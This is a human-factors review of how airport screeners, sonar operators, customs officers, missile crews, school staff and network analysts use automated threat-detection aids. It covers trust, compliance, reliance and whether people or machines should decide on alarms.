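According to one theory, people use an aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* with 80 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors and judged whether each product was faulty by the length of bars on a screen. Half of the products were faulty.

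Working alone, the students had a d' of about 1.8. Half then got an aid that was better than they were (d' of 2.6, right 90% of the time), and the others got one that was worse (d' of 1.05, right 70% of the time). All the students practised with feedback. In the main test, half of each group still got feedback after every decision on whether they had been right.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured behaviour by the shift in each person's criterion:

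compliance = c (working alone) − c (after an alarm)
reliance = c (after silence) − c (working alone)

The two add up to the gap between the operator's two criteria, which we can compare with the ideal gap from the earlier formula.

| Aid | Feedback | Trust (1–5) | Compliance | Reliance | Gap (ideal) | d' with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 (2.5) | 2.5 |
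| Better | No | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 (2.5) | 2.0 |
| Worse | Yes | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 (0.9) | 1.6 |
| Worse | No | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 (0.9) | 1.6 |

Feedback doubled reliance on the better aid and brought the gap close to the ideal, but trust hardly changed. The abstract reports that feedback increased trust, but the results show no significant effect. A manager who used only a trust questionnaire to evaluate the feedback would have concluded that it had no effect.

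Self-confidence after working alone predicted neither compliance nor reliance. Trust after practice predicted reliance (r = 0.31) but not compliance. However, this correlation combines users of both aids, so it may not show that individuals who trust an aid more also rely on it more. People with the better aid trusted it more and relied on it more, as they should. Judging by the group averages, that difference would produce a correlation of about 0.25 even if trust and reliance were unrelated among people with the same aid.

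Wiczorek and Meyer also conclude that the students should have ignored the worse aid, because their sensitivity fell from 1.8 to 1.6 when they had it. But by Meyer and Kuchar's formula, this aid could have raised their sensitivity to about 1.9, and the gaps show that they gave it roughly the right weight. Too much trust is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall. Tiredness or boredom may have contributed, since all the students worked alone first and with the aid afterwards, or their criteria may have varied from one product to the next.

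### How strong is the link?

Patton collected correlations between trust ratings and the use of automation from published experiments. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. The average was 0.15, which means differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in use. At that correlation, a person with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of using the automation more than average.

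Six of the correlations come from research on baggage screening that Huegli and colleagues published in 2022. Trust correlated with compliance at −0.22, −0.11 and −0.03, and with reliance at 0.13, 0.14 and 0.20. So trust did not predict which people would accept the detector's alarms. Similarly, screeners in the 2025 experiment on miscues gave their detector low trust scores but dismissed few of its correct alarms.

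Trust and use are more closely related when researchers compare different aids than when they compare different people. As an aid becomes more reliable, people usually trust it more and use it more. But in *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Patton and Wickens report that better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it changed behaviour. If an airport installs a better detector, screeners' trust could therefore rise a lot while their responses to its alarms change much less.

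Patton's own experiments found a clearer link by taking self-confidence into account. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. The same relationship appeared when people had to detect hostile ships, though Patton asked about trust and self-confidence only at the end, so using the automation may have shaped the ratings. People in these experiments chose whether to use the automation before seeing its advice on the case, so their general opinion of the aid could matter more. A screener who sees a red frame on the monitor can also examine the object inside it, and may base the decision on that object.

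Trust may also affect how carefully people check an aid. In Patton's review, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less (r = −0.31), although this average comes from two studies with 41 people in total. A screener who checked the aid less would spend less time searching bags that had not set off an alarm, and a trust questionnaire might predict this search time better than it predicts compliance.

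Random error in trust questionnaires, especially those with a single question, makes the link between trust and use look weaker than it is. But it can't explain why feedback changed behaviour without changing trust, or why the correlations between trust and compliance in baggage screening were all slightly negative.

### When confidence in oneself is justified

Good operators should follow an aid less than poor ones do, according to the formula for the gap between criteria. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people do this. Sixty students judged whether each rectangle came from a group of short rectangles or a group of long ones. The researchers controlled the students' sensitivity by varying how much the two groups overlapped, and each student worked with both a weak and a strong aid.

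| Students' d' | Aid's d' | Ideal gap between criteria | Actual gap | Best possible joint d' | Actual joint d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students with the easier task followed the aids less, and with the weak aid they gave its advice exactly the right weight. Students who were poor at the task and had a strong aid made the largest error. Their gap was only half as wide as it should have been, and they would have done better by obeying the aid.

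Douer and Meyer treat the gap between how accurate people think the aid is and how accurate they think they are as a measure of trust. If the gap is too narrow, people could be underrating the aid or overrating themselves, as could Bartlett and McCarley's participants. The remedy depends on which belief is wrong, so researchers would need to ask people to estimate both accuracies.

Overconfidence doesn't explain the results of the screening experiments well, though research on decision making gives some reason to suspect it. Wiczorek and Meyer cite findings that people overestimate their performance most on difficult tasks, where an aid could help most. But in the 2020 study, the true alarms that screeners often ignored were on bare explosives, the threats they felt less confident about.

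Wiczorek and Meyer suspect instead that people treat the aid as a teammate. Operators who are responsible for a task may feel they should contribute something even when the aid would do better alone, and may feel obliged to take some notice of a poor aid. They compare this to an experiment on advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice from novices, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received. The idea fits both errors, but the Tel Aviv experiment didn't test it. A future experiment could do so by telling some participants that they are responsible for the result and others that the machine is.

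An airport could at least make screeners' confidence more accurate by telling them how many threats of each type they find without a frame and how many the detector finds. A screener who is excellent at finding guns might learn that she misses most bare explosives, and so has good reason to trust her own judgement about guns but not about explosives.

### Explaining the advice

Many designers hope that people will use an aid better if it is transparent, meaning that they can see how it reached its advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested this with 193 participants who managed uninhabited vehicles. The task was related to threat detection but did not involve detecting threats. Participants chose which of two vehicles should carry out a mission, based on travel time, fuel consumption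 and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two, and its recommendation was correct in either 65% or 90% of cases.

All participants saw the aid's scores for both vehicles. Half also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards it had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. This group could compare the calculation with the map and notice, for example, that the aid had left out a thunderstorm.

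Gegoff and colleagues found that, with the less detailed display, participants handled correct recommendations worse when the aid was unreliable than when it was reliable. The detailed display removed this disadvantage. A recommendation counted as correctly handled only if the participant also judged the aid's information correctly, so the improvement combines better acceptance of good advice with better understanding of it. The detailed display also shortened correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds on average, and participants reported slightly less workload. But trust ratings depended only on the aid's reliability, not on the display.

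The details did not help participants reject wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid, which was correct 90% of the time. Participants rejected 65% of them with the detailed display and 67% with the other display. Gegoff and colleagues think that people stopped checking an aid that was nearly always right. This is plausible, but the researchers did not record where participants looked, and this aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations.

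*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) suggests that the form of the explanation matters. Participants steered a simulated ship away from collisions with advice from an aid that was right 87.5% of the time. Telling them beforehand which factors the aid considered seemed to increase compliance and improve their steering, but showing them how confident the aid was in each recommendation had no benefit. The first result comes from a comparison with an earlier experiment, in which the aid did not account for the rule that ships should normally turn right. People in that experiment already preferred to turn right, so participants in the later study may have complied more because they agreed with the new aid's advice, not because they understood it better. Trust and compliance were again only weakly correlated.

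The detection experiments described earlier, including Zhou's from 2026, likewise found little benefit from confidence displays or general explanations, neither of which gave people anything new to check against the image. The vehicle display may have worked because it gave them something new to check. A similar display for baggage might show the measured density of a framed object beside the density ranges of the explosive it resembles and of common foods. If a screener saw that an apparent block of cheese was too dense to be cheese, she would have a reason to send the bag for further inspection whether or not she trusted the detector.

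## Do the airport findings hold in other security work?

Navies, customs services, armies, schools and companies also use software that marks possible threats for a person to judge. Their work differs from airport screening in how common targets are, how long the operator has to decide, what happens after the operator reports a threat and how serious a false alarm is.

| Work | Time to judge an alarm | What follows a "threat" answer | Cost of a false alarm |
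|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin baggage | Seconds | Staff search the bag | A few minutes |
| Mine hunting by sonar | Usually longer, since the images are recordings | A closer look at the object | Time spent on a rock |
| Customs cargo | Usually longer, since a container can wait | Officers open the container | Labour and delayed freight |
| Air defence | About a minute or less | A missile launch | Possibly the lives of a friendly crew |
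| School cameras | A minute or two | Police go to the school | Armed officers confront a student |
| Computer networks | Minutes to hours | An investigation | An analyst's time, sometimes an interrupted service |

According to the criterion formula, the prevalence of threats and the consequences of errors should shift an operator's two criteria together, without changing the gap between them. Because these differ between jobs, we should not expect soldiers or customs officers to accept the same share of alarms as airport screeners. But if people underweight good aids because of how they combine evidence, they should do so in other work too.

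Prevalence can be even lower than at an airport. Baltimore's city school system uses walk-through scanners made by Evolv in 27 high schools. About 14,000 students enter each morning and roughly 30% of entries set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next, up to the time of the CBS report. School officials think the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, but the scanners would also find few weapons if students rarely brought them anyway or if the scanners missed them.

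Staff at a school entrance can check an alarm by looking in the bag, but when the next step is to launch a missile, the operator at the screen may be the last person able to correct the machine. An airport can justify acting on every alarm because a false alarm causes only minutes of delay. If a mistaken launch is as bad as a missed attack, a missile crew should fire only when the target is more likely hostile than not.

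### Mines on the seabed

Sonar produces more images of the seabed than operators can easily search, so navies use software that puts a rectangle around objects resembling mines. Designers give the software a low threshold for marking objects because a missed mine can sink a ship. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested how this low threshold affects the operator. Their 70 participants, recruited at a Canadian university, searched sonar images and clicked either on a mine or on a box labelled "no mine". Half of the images contained a synthetic mine.

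Every participant worked with two versions of the aid. Both were correct on 83% of images and had a d' of about 2, so they differed almost entirely in criterion.

| Version of the aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV (calculated) | Silent images that had a mine (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 78% | 12% | 87% | 20% |
| Lenient | 90% | 24% | 79% | 12% |

The false alarms did not produce a cry-wolf effect. Participants who knew nothing about the false alarm rate were slightly more willing to report a mine when the aid alarmed more often (their average criterion was 1.01 instead of 1.12). The criterion barely changed among those who knew the rate (1.12 to 1.09). Knocton and colleagues consider the uninformed group's shift undesirable because mines were equally common throughout, and suggest automation bias as a cause. But the shift was small. Most alarms were correct even with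 the lenient aid, so participants had little reason to start ignoring them.

The participants still used the aid badly. They were right on 81% of images with the strict version and 82% with the lenient one, compared with 84% in a later block without the aid. A person and an aid with such similar accuracy should do clearly better together than either alone, unless they make the same mistakes.

Participants' criterion was above 1 and their accuracy was 82%, which together mean that nearly all their errors were missed mines. They must have found roughly two thirds of the mines, while the lenient aid marked 90%, so they rejected at least about a quarter of its correct marks. This estimate uses group averages, and some of the "misses" may have been clicks that landed just outside the mine. Still, it agrees with the airport result that people dismiss many true alarms, and a low PPV can't be the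 reason here.

Knocton and colleagues advise caution with aids that have a high false alarm rate, because sensitivity was significantly lower with the lenient version of the aid than in the later unaided block. But sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the experiment gives little reason to attribute the lower sensitivity to the lenient version's additional false alarms.

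Informed participants trusted the aid more than uninformed ones but didn't detect mines significantly better. They had also read that the aid would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials. The real figures were 12% and 6%, because the stated rates applied only to images without a mine. They trusted the aid more despite reading these exaggerated rates, which is further evidence that trust ratings are a poor guide to how well people use an aid.

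All the participants were novices who received no feedback after the training block. A trained sonar operator would recognise more of the aid's mistakes, and perhaps more of its correct marks.

### Cargo at customs

Customs officers search X-ray images of whole containers for cigarettes, drugs and weapons. Many goods are legal if the sender has declared them, so officers also check the image against the waybill, which lists the freight. In the EU research project ACXIS, CASRA tested whether red frames around suspicious areas help officers. The study included 46 Dutch and 21 Swiss customs employees. One group had neither training nor the frames, another trained on a simulator for four months, and a third had both the training and the frames.

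The detection software was unfinished, so experts placed the frames by hand. They marked 75% of the illicit goods and put a false alarm on 25% of the harmless images. Illicit goods appeared in a quarter of the images, so half of the alarms were correct. The aid was right 75% of the time, just above the 70% or so that Wickens and Dixon estimated an aid needs to be useful.

Employees with the aid found more illicit goods than those with training alone. Their false alarm rate did not rise, which means their sensitivity improved and they were not simply more willing to report something. The advantage was about the same before and after the training, so a few hours of practice did not replace the aid or teach people to use it better. Expertise built over years may matter more, since the certified screeners in the 2019 airport experiment got no clear benefit from their aid.

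The gain was largest for guns, which CASRA suggests were small in the container images and easy to overlook without a frame. A frame mostly solves this problem, because officers can recognise a gun once they look at it. At the airport, however, aids helped most with bare explosives, which can still look like food inside a frame.

Another part of the study clearly supports the airport findings on unmarked threats. Here the aid marked anomalies in the container's structure but could not detect anything in the freight. Half of the illicit goods were in the structure and half in the freight. Employees with this aid found more of the goods in the structure but missed more of those in the freight. CASRA attributes this to the aid drawing their attention towards the structure.

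This resembles the 2025 experiment on miscues, but the customs study also included people who had no aid. The comparison shows that an aid can make people worse at finding what it doesn't cover than they would be without it. If smugglers hid most of their goods in the freight, a customs service using such an aid could lose more detections than it gained.

The experts' frames are a weakness of the study. Experts presumably put false alarms on things that look suspicious to a person, whereas software may mark objects that no officer would take seriously. Officers might therefore find false alarms from real software easier to dismiss.

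### Friend or foe

Soldiers use aids for combat identification, deciding whether a person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly. A common type sends a coded signal, and friendly transponders reply. A reply is strong evidence that the target is friendly. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, had 24 participants identify targets in a simulation, with and without an aid. The half who were told how reliable the aid's "unknown" response was adjusted their criterion to its reliability more appropriately than the rest. Knocton and colleagues found much less benefit from informing people, probably because they varied only the aid's threshold, while Wang and colleagues varied how informative the response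 was, which gave their participants more to gain from knowing its reliability.

Explanations can also make people rely on an aid too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students photographs of terrain in which a camouflaged soldier might be hiding. The students expected the aid to be good, then lost trust in it after seeing its mistakes, even when it was reliable. An explanation of why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when that reliance wasn't justified. In the luggage experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, a short explanation of the same kind changed neither detection nor compliance. We can't tell from the two studies whether the wording, the task or something else caused the different results.

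Unlike errors in these simulations, errors in combat have killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft after its software classified them as missiles. They killed both crew members of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

The inquiries give some support to automation bias as an explanation. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at identifying false alarms. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic.

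But the British board also found failures unrelated to the crew's attitude. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was broad enough to cover weapons from all over the world, and the descending Tornado fitted it. The Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly, most likely because of a fault. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had about a minute to decide without the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

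We can't easily say that the crew gave the classification too much weight, because they had very little other information. A screener who doubts a red frame can look at the object inside it, but a Patriot crew sees symbols and flight data from the same system that made the classification. The transponder and the link to headquarters should have provided independent evidence, but both failed.

The crew also behaved differently from screeners, who dismiss alarms most often when they can make out little in the image. One likely reason is that an anti-radiation missile the crew failed to identify would have struck their own radar, whereas a screener who misses a dummy bomb risks a poor test result.

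Enemy missiles were rare, which made such an accident more likely. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It noted that with so many friendly aircraft passing so many Patriot radars, even a very improbable failure could kill someone on the coalition side. The same calculation applies to red frames at a checkpoint, but no one could search the aircraft before acting on the alarm.

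### A snack bag at a school

Baltimore County's schools use software from Omnilert to look for guns in security camera footage. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software raised an alert about a 16-year-old who was waiting for a ride home from Kenwood High School after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Minutes later, police pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

The people whose job was to judge the alert had already rejected it. A company spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first, thought it showed a gun and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police, describes what happened next. The alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police official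 who worked with the schools had cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol arrived at 7:23.

The principal had received the alert by text message, although the district says such texts to administrators are only for information. According to The Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the link, watched the video and enlarged the picture. Someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text announcing the cancellation, and the principal said they noticed it only after talking to the police.

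Some later accounts conflict with this sequence. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* can be read as placing the cancellation after the police search, but the official times put it about 17 minutes before the first patrol arrived. Four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. Their lawyer said in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which implies that the principal knew about it. The inspector general's account does not support that. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the students allege in their complaint that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer, and that the officer forwarded it to police. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

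Not everyone in this case believed the machine. The three reviewers dismissed the false alarm within two minutes, as screeners usually do. Omnilert's team accepted the same alarm, perhaps because its role was to pass on anything that might be a gun. The spokesman said that most people would still see a gun in the picture even if they knew there wasn't one. But body camera footage shows several officers deciding, after they had searched the student, that the picture looked more like a bag (WMAR-2 News, *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*). By then they knew he was unarmed, which made the bag easier to recognise.

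In Baltimore County, the failure came after the judgement. At an airport checkpoint, the screener's decision determines where the bag goes, and a colleague can't send it to be searched because of an earlier alarm. In Baltimore County, the alarm and its cancellation were separate messages, and 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. If any recipient can start a response, the group follows the "either one" rule for combining two judgements, which catches more targets but adds up everyone's false alarms. If each of 15 people mistakenly acted on one cancelled alert in 10,000, the police would respond needlessly to about 15 in 10,000.

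Staff in this district have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. If we take 1% as the share of alerts that are real threats (the PPV), sending armed officers to every alert would be justified only if missing a gun were at least 99 times as bad as confronting a harmless student with guns drawn. Some people might accept that ratio after a school shooting, but a confrontation can also end in a death. Human review is meant to avoid making this tradeoff for every alert.

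The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that the county had had no false positives. But he also described alerts about students with toy weapons, so he may not count false positives the way this comparison requires.

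An absence of alerts is also weak evidence of safety. Omnilert's system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025, CBS News noted in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Cameras can't show a concealed weapon, so a school that relies on them to find one makes the same mistake as a screener who expects an explosives detector to find knives.

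### Alerts on computer networks

Companies also use software to watch their computer networks for signs of an attack, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. Targets are rarer here than in almost any experiment. In *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a network that produces a million records a day, 20 of them from attacks. A detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the 5% rate that airports hoped CT scanners would achieve, it would raise 50,000 false alarms a day.

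AI triage software assesses these alerts before or alongside the analyst, and may close some without showing them to anyone. Closing alerts this way resembles alarm-only viewing, because the analyst cannot correct a wrongly closed alert. If the software only adds its assessment and the analyst still decides, the airport experiments suggest that analysts may overrule correct warnings that look like routine activity, and may search less widely after checking the activity the software flagged.

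The time saved per alert doesn't measure either risk. To measure them, a company would have to show analysts known attacks and harmless events, with and without the software's verdict, and count their errors separately for cases where the software was right and where it was wrong. A company also has an advantage over an airport, because network records often survive, while nobody can reopen a bag that left the checkpoint last month. When investigators discover an intrusion, they may be able to find out whether the software raised an alert at the time, and whether a person or the software closed it.

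## Should the operator or the machine decide what happens to an alarm?

An airport that installs an explosives detector can let screeners dismiss its alarms at the monitor (on-screen alarm resolution) or send every alarmed bag to secondary search (an automated decision). Most countries have chosen automated decisions. The right choice depends on how many true alarms screeners would dismiss, how many searches they would save, and whether search staff can handle the searches that remain.

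### A direct comparison at two airports

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared on-screen alarm resolution and automated decision with unaided screening. Professional screeners from two international airports took part in the two experiments. The human and machine together detected more with automated decision than with on-screen alarm resolution or no aid. The false alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers considered it acceptable for a working checkpoint.

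Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well without help, so the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job became substantially better at detecting both. The screeners at the two airports differed in their familiarity with such aids as well as in experience, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

Sterchi's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, summarises what appear to be the same experiments more narrowly. When screeners could dismiss alarms, the detector helped only the inexperienced ones, and only with complete bombs. Detection of bare explosives, the threat that airports buy the detector to find, improved only when screeners could not dismiss an alarm. Letting screeners dismiss alarms does not always remove all of this benefit, since screeners in the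 2020 experiment with multi-view detectors found many more bare explosives with a good detector even though they could dismiss its alarms.

When the decision is automated, every false alarm from the detector leads to a search, so the checkpoint's false alarm rate can't be lower than the detector's. Because the checkpoint's rate was only slightly higher than with on-screen alarm resolution, the detector can't have raised many more false alarms than the screeners were already sending to be searched. An airport whose detector alarms on 20% of harmless bags, and whose screeners clear most of those alarms, should expect a much larger rise in false alarms if it automates the decision.

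### Bombs inside laptops

Passengers at most airports have had to take laptops and other large electronic devices out of their bags. European rules allow them to leave devices inside if the airport uses an explosives detector of standard C2, which saves time but makes the images harder to judge. The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, in which screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms, was meant to help airports decide whether to allow this. Airports can also either let screeners resolve alarms or search every alarmed bag, so there are four possible procedures.

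In one study, 98 screeners each judged 384 images. Sixteen images contained a bomb built into a device, and the detector marked 12 of them. One group saw devices in trays without the detector's help, a second saw them in trays with it, and a third saw them inside packed bags with it. For devices in trays, the detector helped screeners find more bombs but nearly doubled their false alarm rate.

All the aided screeners could dismiss alarms, so the experiment did not test an automated decision. We can estimate its effect by counting as found every bomb that the detector marked, and assuming that screeners would search the other images as they did in the experiment. The last column assumes a prevalence of 2%.

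| Where the device was | Bombs found when screeners could dismiss alarms | Bombs found if staff searched every alarmed bag | Extra needless searches per extra bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a tray | 54% | 85% | 12 |
| In a bag | 39% | 80% | 10 |

Leaving devices in bags lowers detection by 15 percentage points if screeners can dismiss alarms, but by only about five if they can't. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend letting passengers leave their devices inside, provided that staff search every bag that triggers an alarm.

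This recommendation depends heavily on how the researchers simulated the detector. They placed the frames by hand and gave the detector the same hit rate in both conditions. A real detector may find fewer explosives when a laptop lies among cables, shoes and chargers. An airport would need to measure its own detector's hit rate on packed bags before accepting the estimate of 80%.

Screeners would still have to look for the quarter of bombs that raised no alarm, and they missed 60% of these in trays and 82% in bags. Huegli and colleagues blame too much reliance on the detector, though they also call that reliance rational, because only four of the 338 images without an alarm contained a bomb. The evidence for over-reliance is weak for the tray group. Screeners without an aid found fewer bombs than the aided tray group's 54%, so they missed more than 46% of all bombs. To show that the lack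 of an alarm caused additional misses, the researchers would have to compare how often both groups found the same four bombs.

Screeners were good at finding guns and knives, and the explosives detector neither helped nor hindered them. But no image of a gun or knife had a red frame, so the experiment couldn't show the distraction that miscues cause.

### How many alarms the search table can handle

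Whether an airport can search every alarmed bag depends mainly on the false alarm rate. *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput* (Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2016) studied this with a computer model that follows bags through a checkpoint one event at a time. As CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) describes, the study varied the detector's false alarm rate over 15 levels, along with the screeners' experience and the time staff needed to resolve an alarm with a trace test. It simulated one hour of screening 200 times for each of 192 conditions, or 38,400 hours, which would take about six years at a real checkpoint.

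In Sterchi's simulation, throughput fell as the detector's false alarm rate rose, and it was higher when alarms were resolved quickly and screeners raised few false alarms of their own. CASRA's 5% limit for searches without extra staff is based on this simulation.

A small calculation shows why the difference is so large. Suppose a lane handles 200 bags an hour, screeners send on 5% of them for reasons unrelated to the detector, and one employee at the search table needs two minutes per bag. If bags arrive at random and search times vary, queueing theory gives the average wait before a search begins as

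wait = search time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the employee is busy.

| Additional bags sent on because of alarms | Searches per hour | Work per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5% | 20 | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10% | 30 | 60 minutes | Keeps growing |
| 20% | 50 | 100 minutes | Keeps growing |

At 5%, the employee has time for the extra searches. At 10%, the employee has no spare time, so each random cluster of alarms adds to a queue that never clears. At 20%, the airport needs a second employee or a much faster test. If a search took one minute instead of two, one person could only just handle the 50 bags, with an average wait of five minutes. An airport can therefore make automated decisions practical either by speeding up the search or by buying a better detector.

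The 5% limit comes from a model and will differ between checkpoints. CASRA's 2018 newsletter warns that security staff sometimes change procedures when they find easier ways to work, so a real checkpoint may not behave like the simulated one. A growing queue also gives staff a reason to search each bag less thoroughly. Quicker searches would keep passengers moving, but a simulation that measures only throughput wouldn't show any explosives that staff missed.

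### What the right to dismiss alarms is worth

The argument for letting screeners decide is that they clear false alarms, find threats that the detector misses, and may recognise a threat that nobody has seen before. Earlier experiments confirmed the first two, although screeners missed most bombs inside electronic devices when the detector hadn't marked them.

In another study in Sterchi's thesis, screeners found more novel threats when they changed their response tendency, and those who were good at recognising everyday objects found more than others. This makes sense because somebody who knows what a hairdryer, a bicycle pump and a camera look like in an X-ray image can notice an object that resembles none of them. Software that recognises only the kinds of item in its training images has no comparable basis for marking such an object.

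But screeners need the right to dismiss alarms only to clear false ones. With an automated decision, they can still find missed bombs and unfamiliar weapons in bags without an alarm. They can't do this with alarm-only viewing, so unfamiliar threats are a good argument against alarm-only viewing but a weak one against an automated decision.

The main argument for letting the machine decide is that the image gives a screener weaker evidence than the alarm does. If she dismisses an alarm because the object looks like a block of cheese, she overrides a measurement of its material based on its appearance. A trace test at the search table provides new and better evidence. Sending every bag that triggers an alarm to the table automatically also prevents screeners from clearing bags because frequent false alarms have made them distrust the machine (the cry-wolf effect).

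In theory, a good operator should still be allowed to dismiss some alarms. We can compare the ideal operator from the earlier example (d' of 1.5, with the 86%/20% detector) with the same operator when the machine decides what happens to each alarm.

| Who decides about alarms | Targets found | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal operator | 87% | 14% |
| Machine | 91% | 22% |

At 2% prevalence, an ideal operator who dismisses alarms avoids about 110 needless searches for each target let through. By the earlier estimate, real screeners avoid only about 20 for each explosive they dismiss with this detector, and about five with a CT-based one. If an airport considers a missed explosive 50 times as bad as a needless search, it should let the ideal operator dismiss alarms, but should not let real screeners do so.

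Letting screeners dismiss alarms is less worthwhile with the newer detector because it raises fewer false alarms for them to clear. Better detectors therefore strengthen the case for an automated decision, both because the searches become more practical to carry out and because human judgement can prevent fewer unnecessary ones.

### Explosives and knives

The same calculation can give a different result for knives. A screener may overlook a knife in a crowded image, but she can usually recognise it once a frame marks it. She may mistake a bare explosive for food even when a frame marks it.

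Suppose a shape detector marks 90% of knives and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless bags, roughly what vendors claim. If 20 of 1,000 bags contain a knife, it produces 18 true and 49 false alarms. If screeners accept 95% of the true alarms and dismiss 95% of the false ones, they avoid about 47 searches and let through an average of 0.9 knives that the detector had marked. That is about 52 searches avoided per missed knife, ten times the figure for explosives with a CT-based detector. A missed knife also endangers fewer people than a missed bomb, so the dismissals are easier to justify.

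The figure of 95% for how many true alarms screeners accept is a guess, and the result depends strongly on it. If they accepted only 80%, they would save just 13 searches per missed knife. A knife that points straight at the camera may remain hard to recognise even inside a frame. The two studies of bombs used explosives detectors, so they can't show how often screeners dismiss correct alarms on knives.

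An airport with both detectors could make explosives alarms binding and let screeners resolve knife alarms at the monitor. Staff at the search table would then have to deal with false alarms from only the explosives detector. The frames for the two kinds of alarm would need to look clearly different on the screen, because a screener who mistook an explosives alarm for a knife alarm might dismiss it after seeing no blade.

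The airport could not make a similar distinction between bare explosives and complete bombs. The detector reacts to the material in both, and its frame doesn't show which kind of threat it has found. Letting only experienced screeners dismiss explosives alarms wouldn't help much either. In the 2018 experiments, they needed help with bare explosives but not with complete bombs, and they would be likely to dismiss the alarms for bare explosives.

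### Body scanners without image operators

At US airports, software already makes one image judgement that people used to make. After a man tried to blow up a flight on 25 December 2009, the TSA sped up its introduction of full-body scanners. At first, image operators in separate rooms told officers at the scanner whether somebody needed further screening. From July 2011, the agency replaced these operators with automated target recognition software, and by June 2013 all its scanners had it.

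Congress required the change because of privacy concerns, so the change is not evidence that the software found more threats than the operators did. The law did allow the TSA to extend the deadline if the automated scanners were not substantially as effective as the earlier ones or needed more testing.

*Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what the TSA knew about the result. GAO analysed tests of the scanners from 2009 to 2012 to compare the false alarm rates of the two versions. But the TSA judged the automated version's effectiveness by laboratory results that did not reflect the combined performance of the machine, its staff and their procedures. An officer still has to search the part of the passenger's body that the machine marks, and the laboratory results didn't include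 how often the officer finds the object.

The TSA had a way to collect this information. Its rules required airport staff to run drills with dummy bombs, partly to train officers to resolve the anomalies that the scanners marked. Staff at about half of the airports with scanners reported no results from scanner drills between March 2011 and February 2013. The TSA told GAO that it was unclear which of its offices should enforce the rule. GAO concluded that the TSA knew little about how well officers resolved the scanners' alarms. TSA officials agreed that tests should cover people and procedures as well as technology, and said they were planning such an assessment.

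The missing figure matters because a threat has to pass through both steps before anyone stops it:

threats found = detector's hit rate × share of correct alarms on which the officer finds the object.

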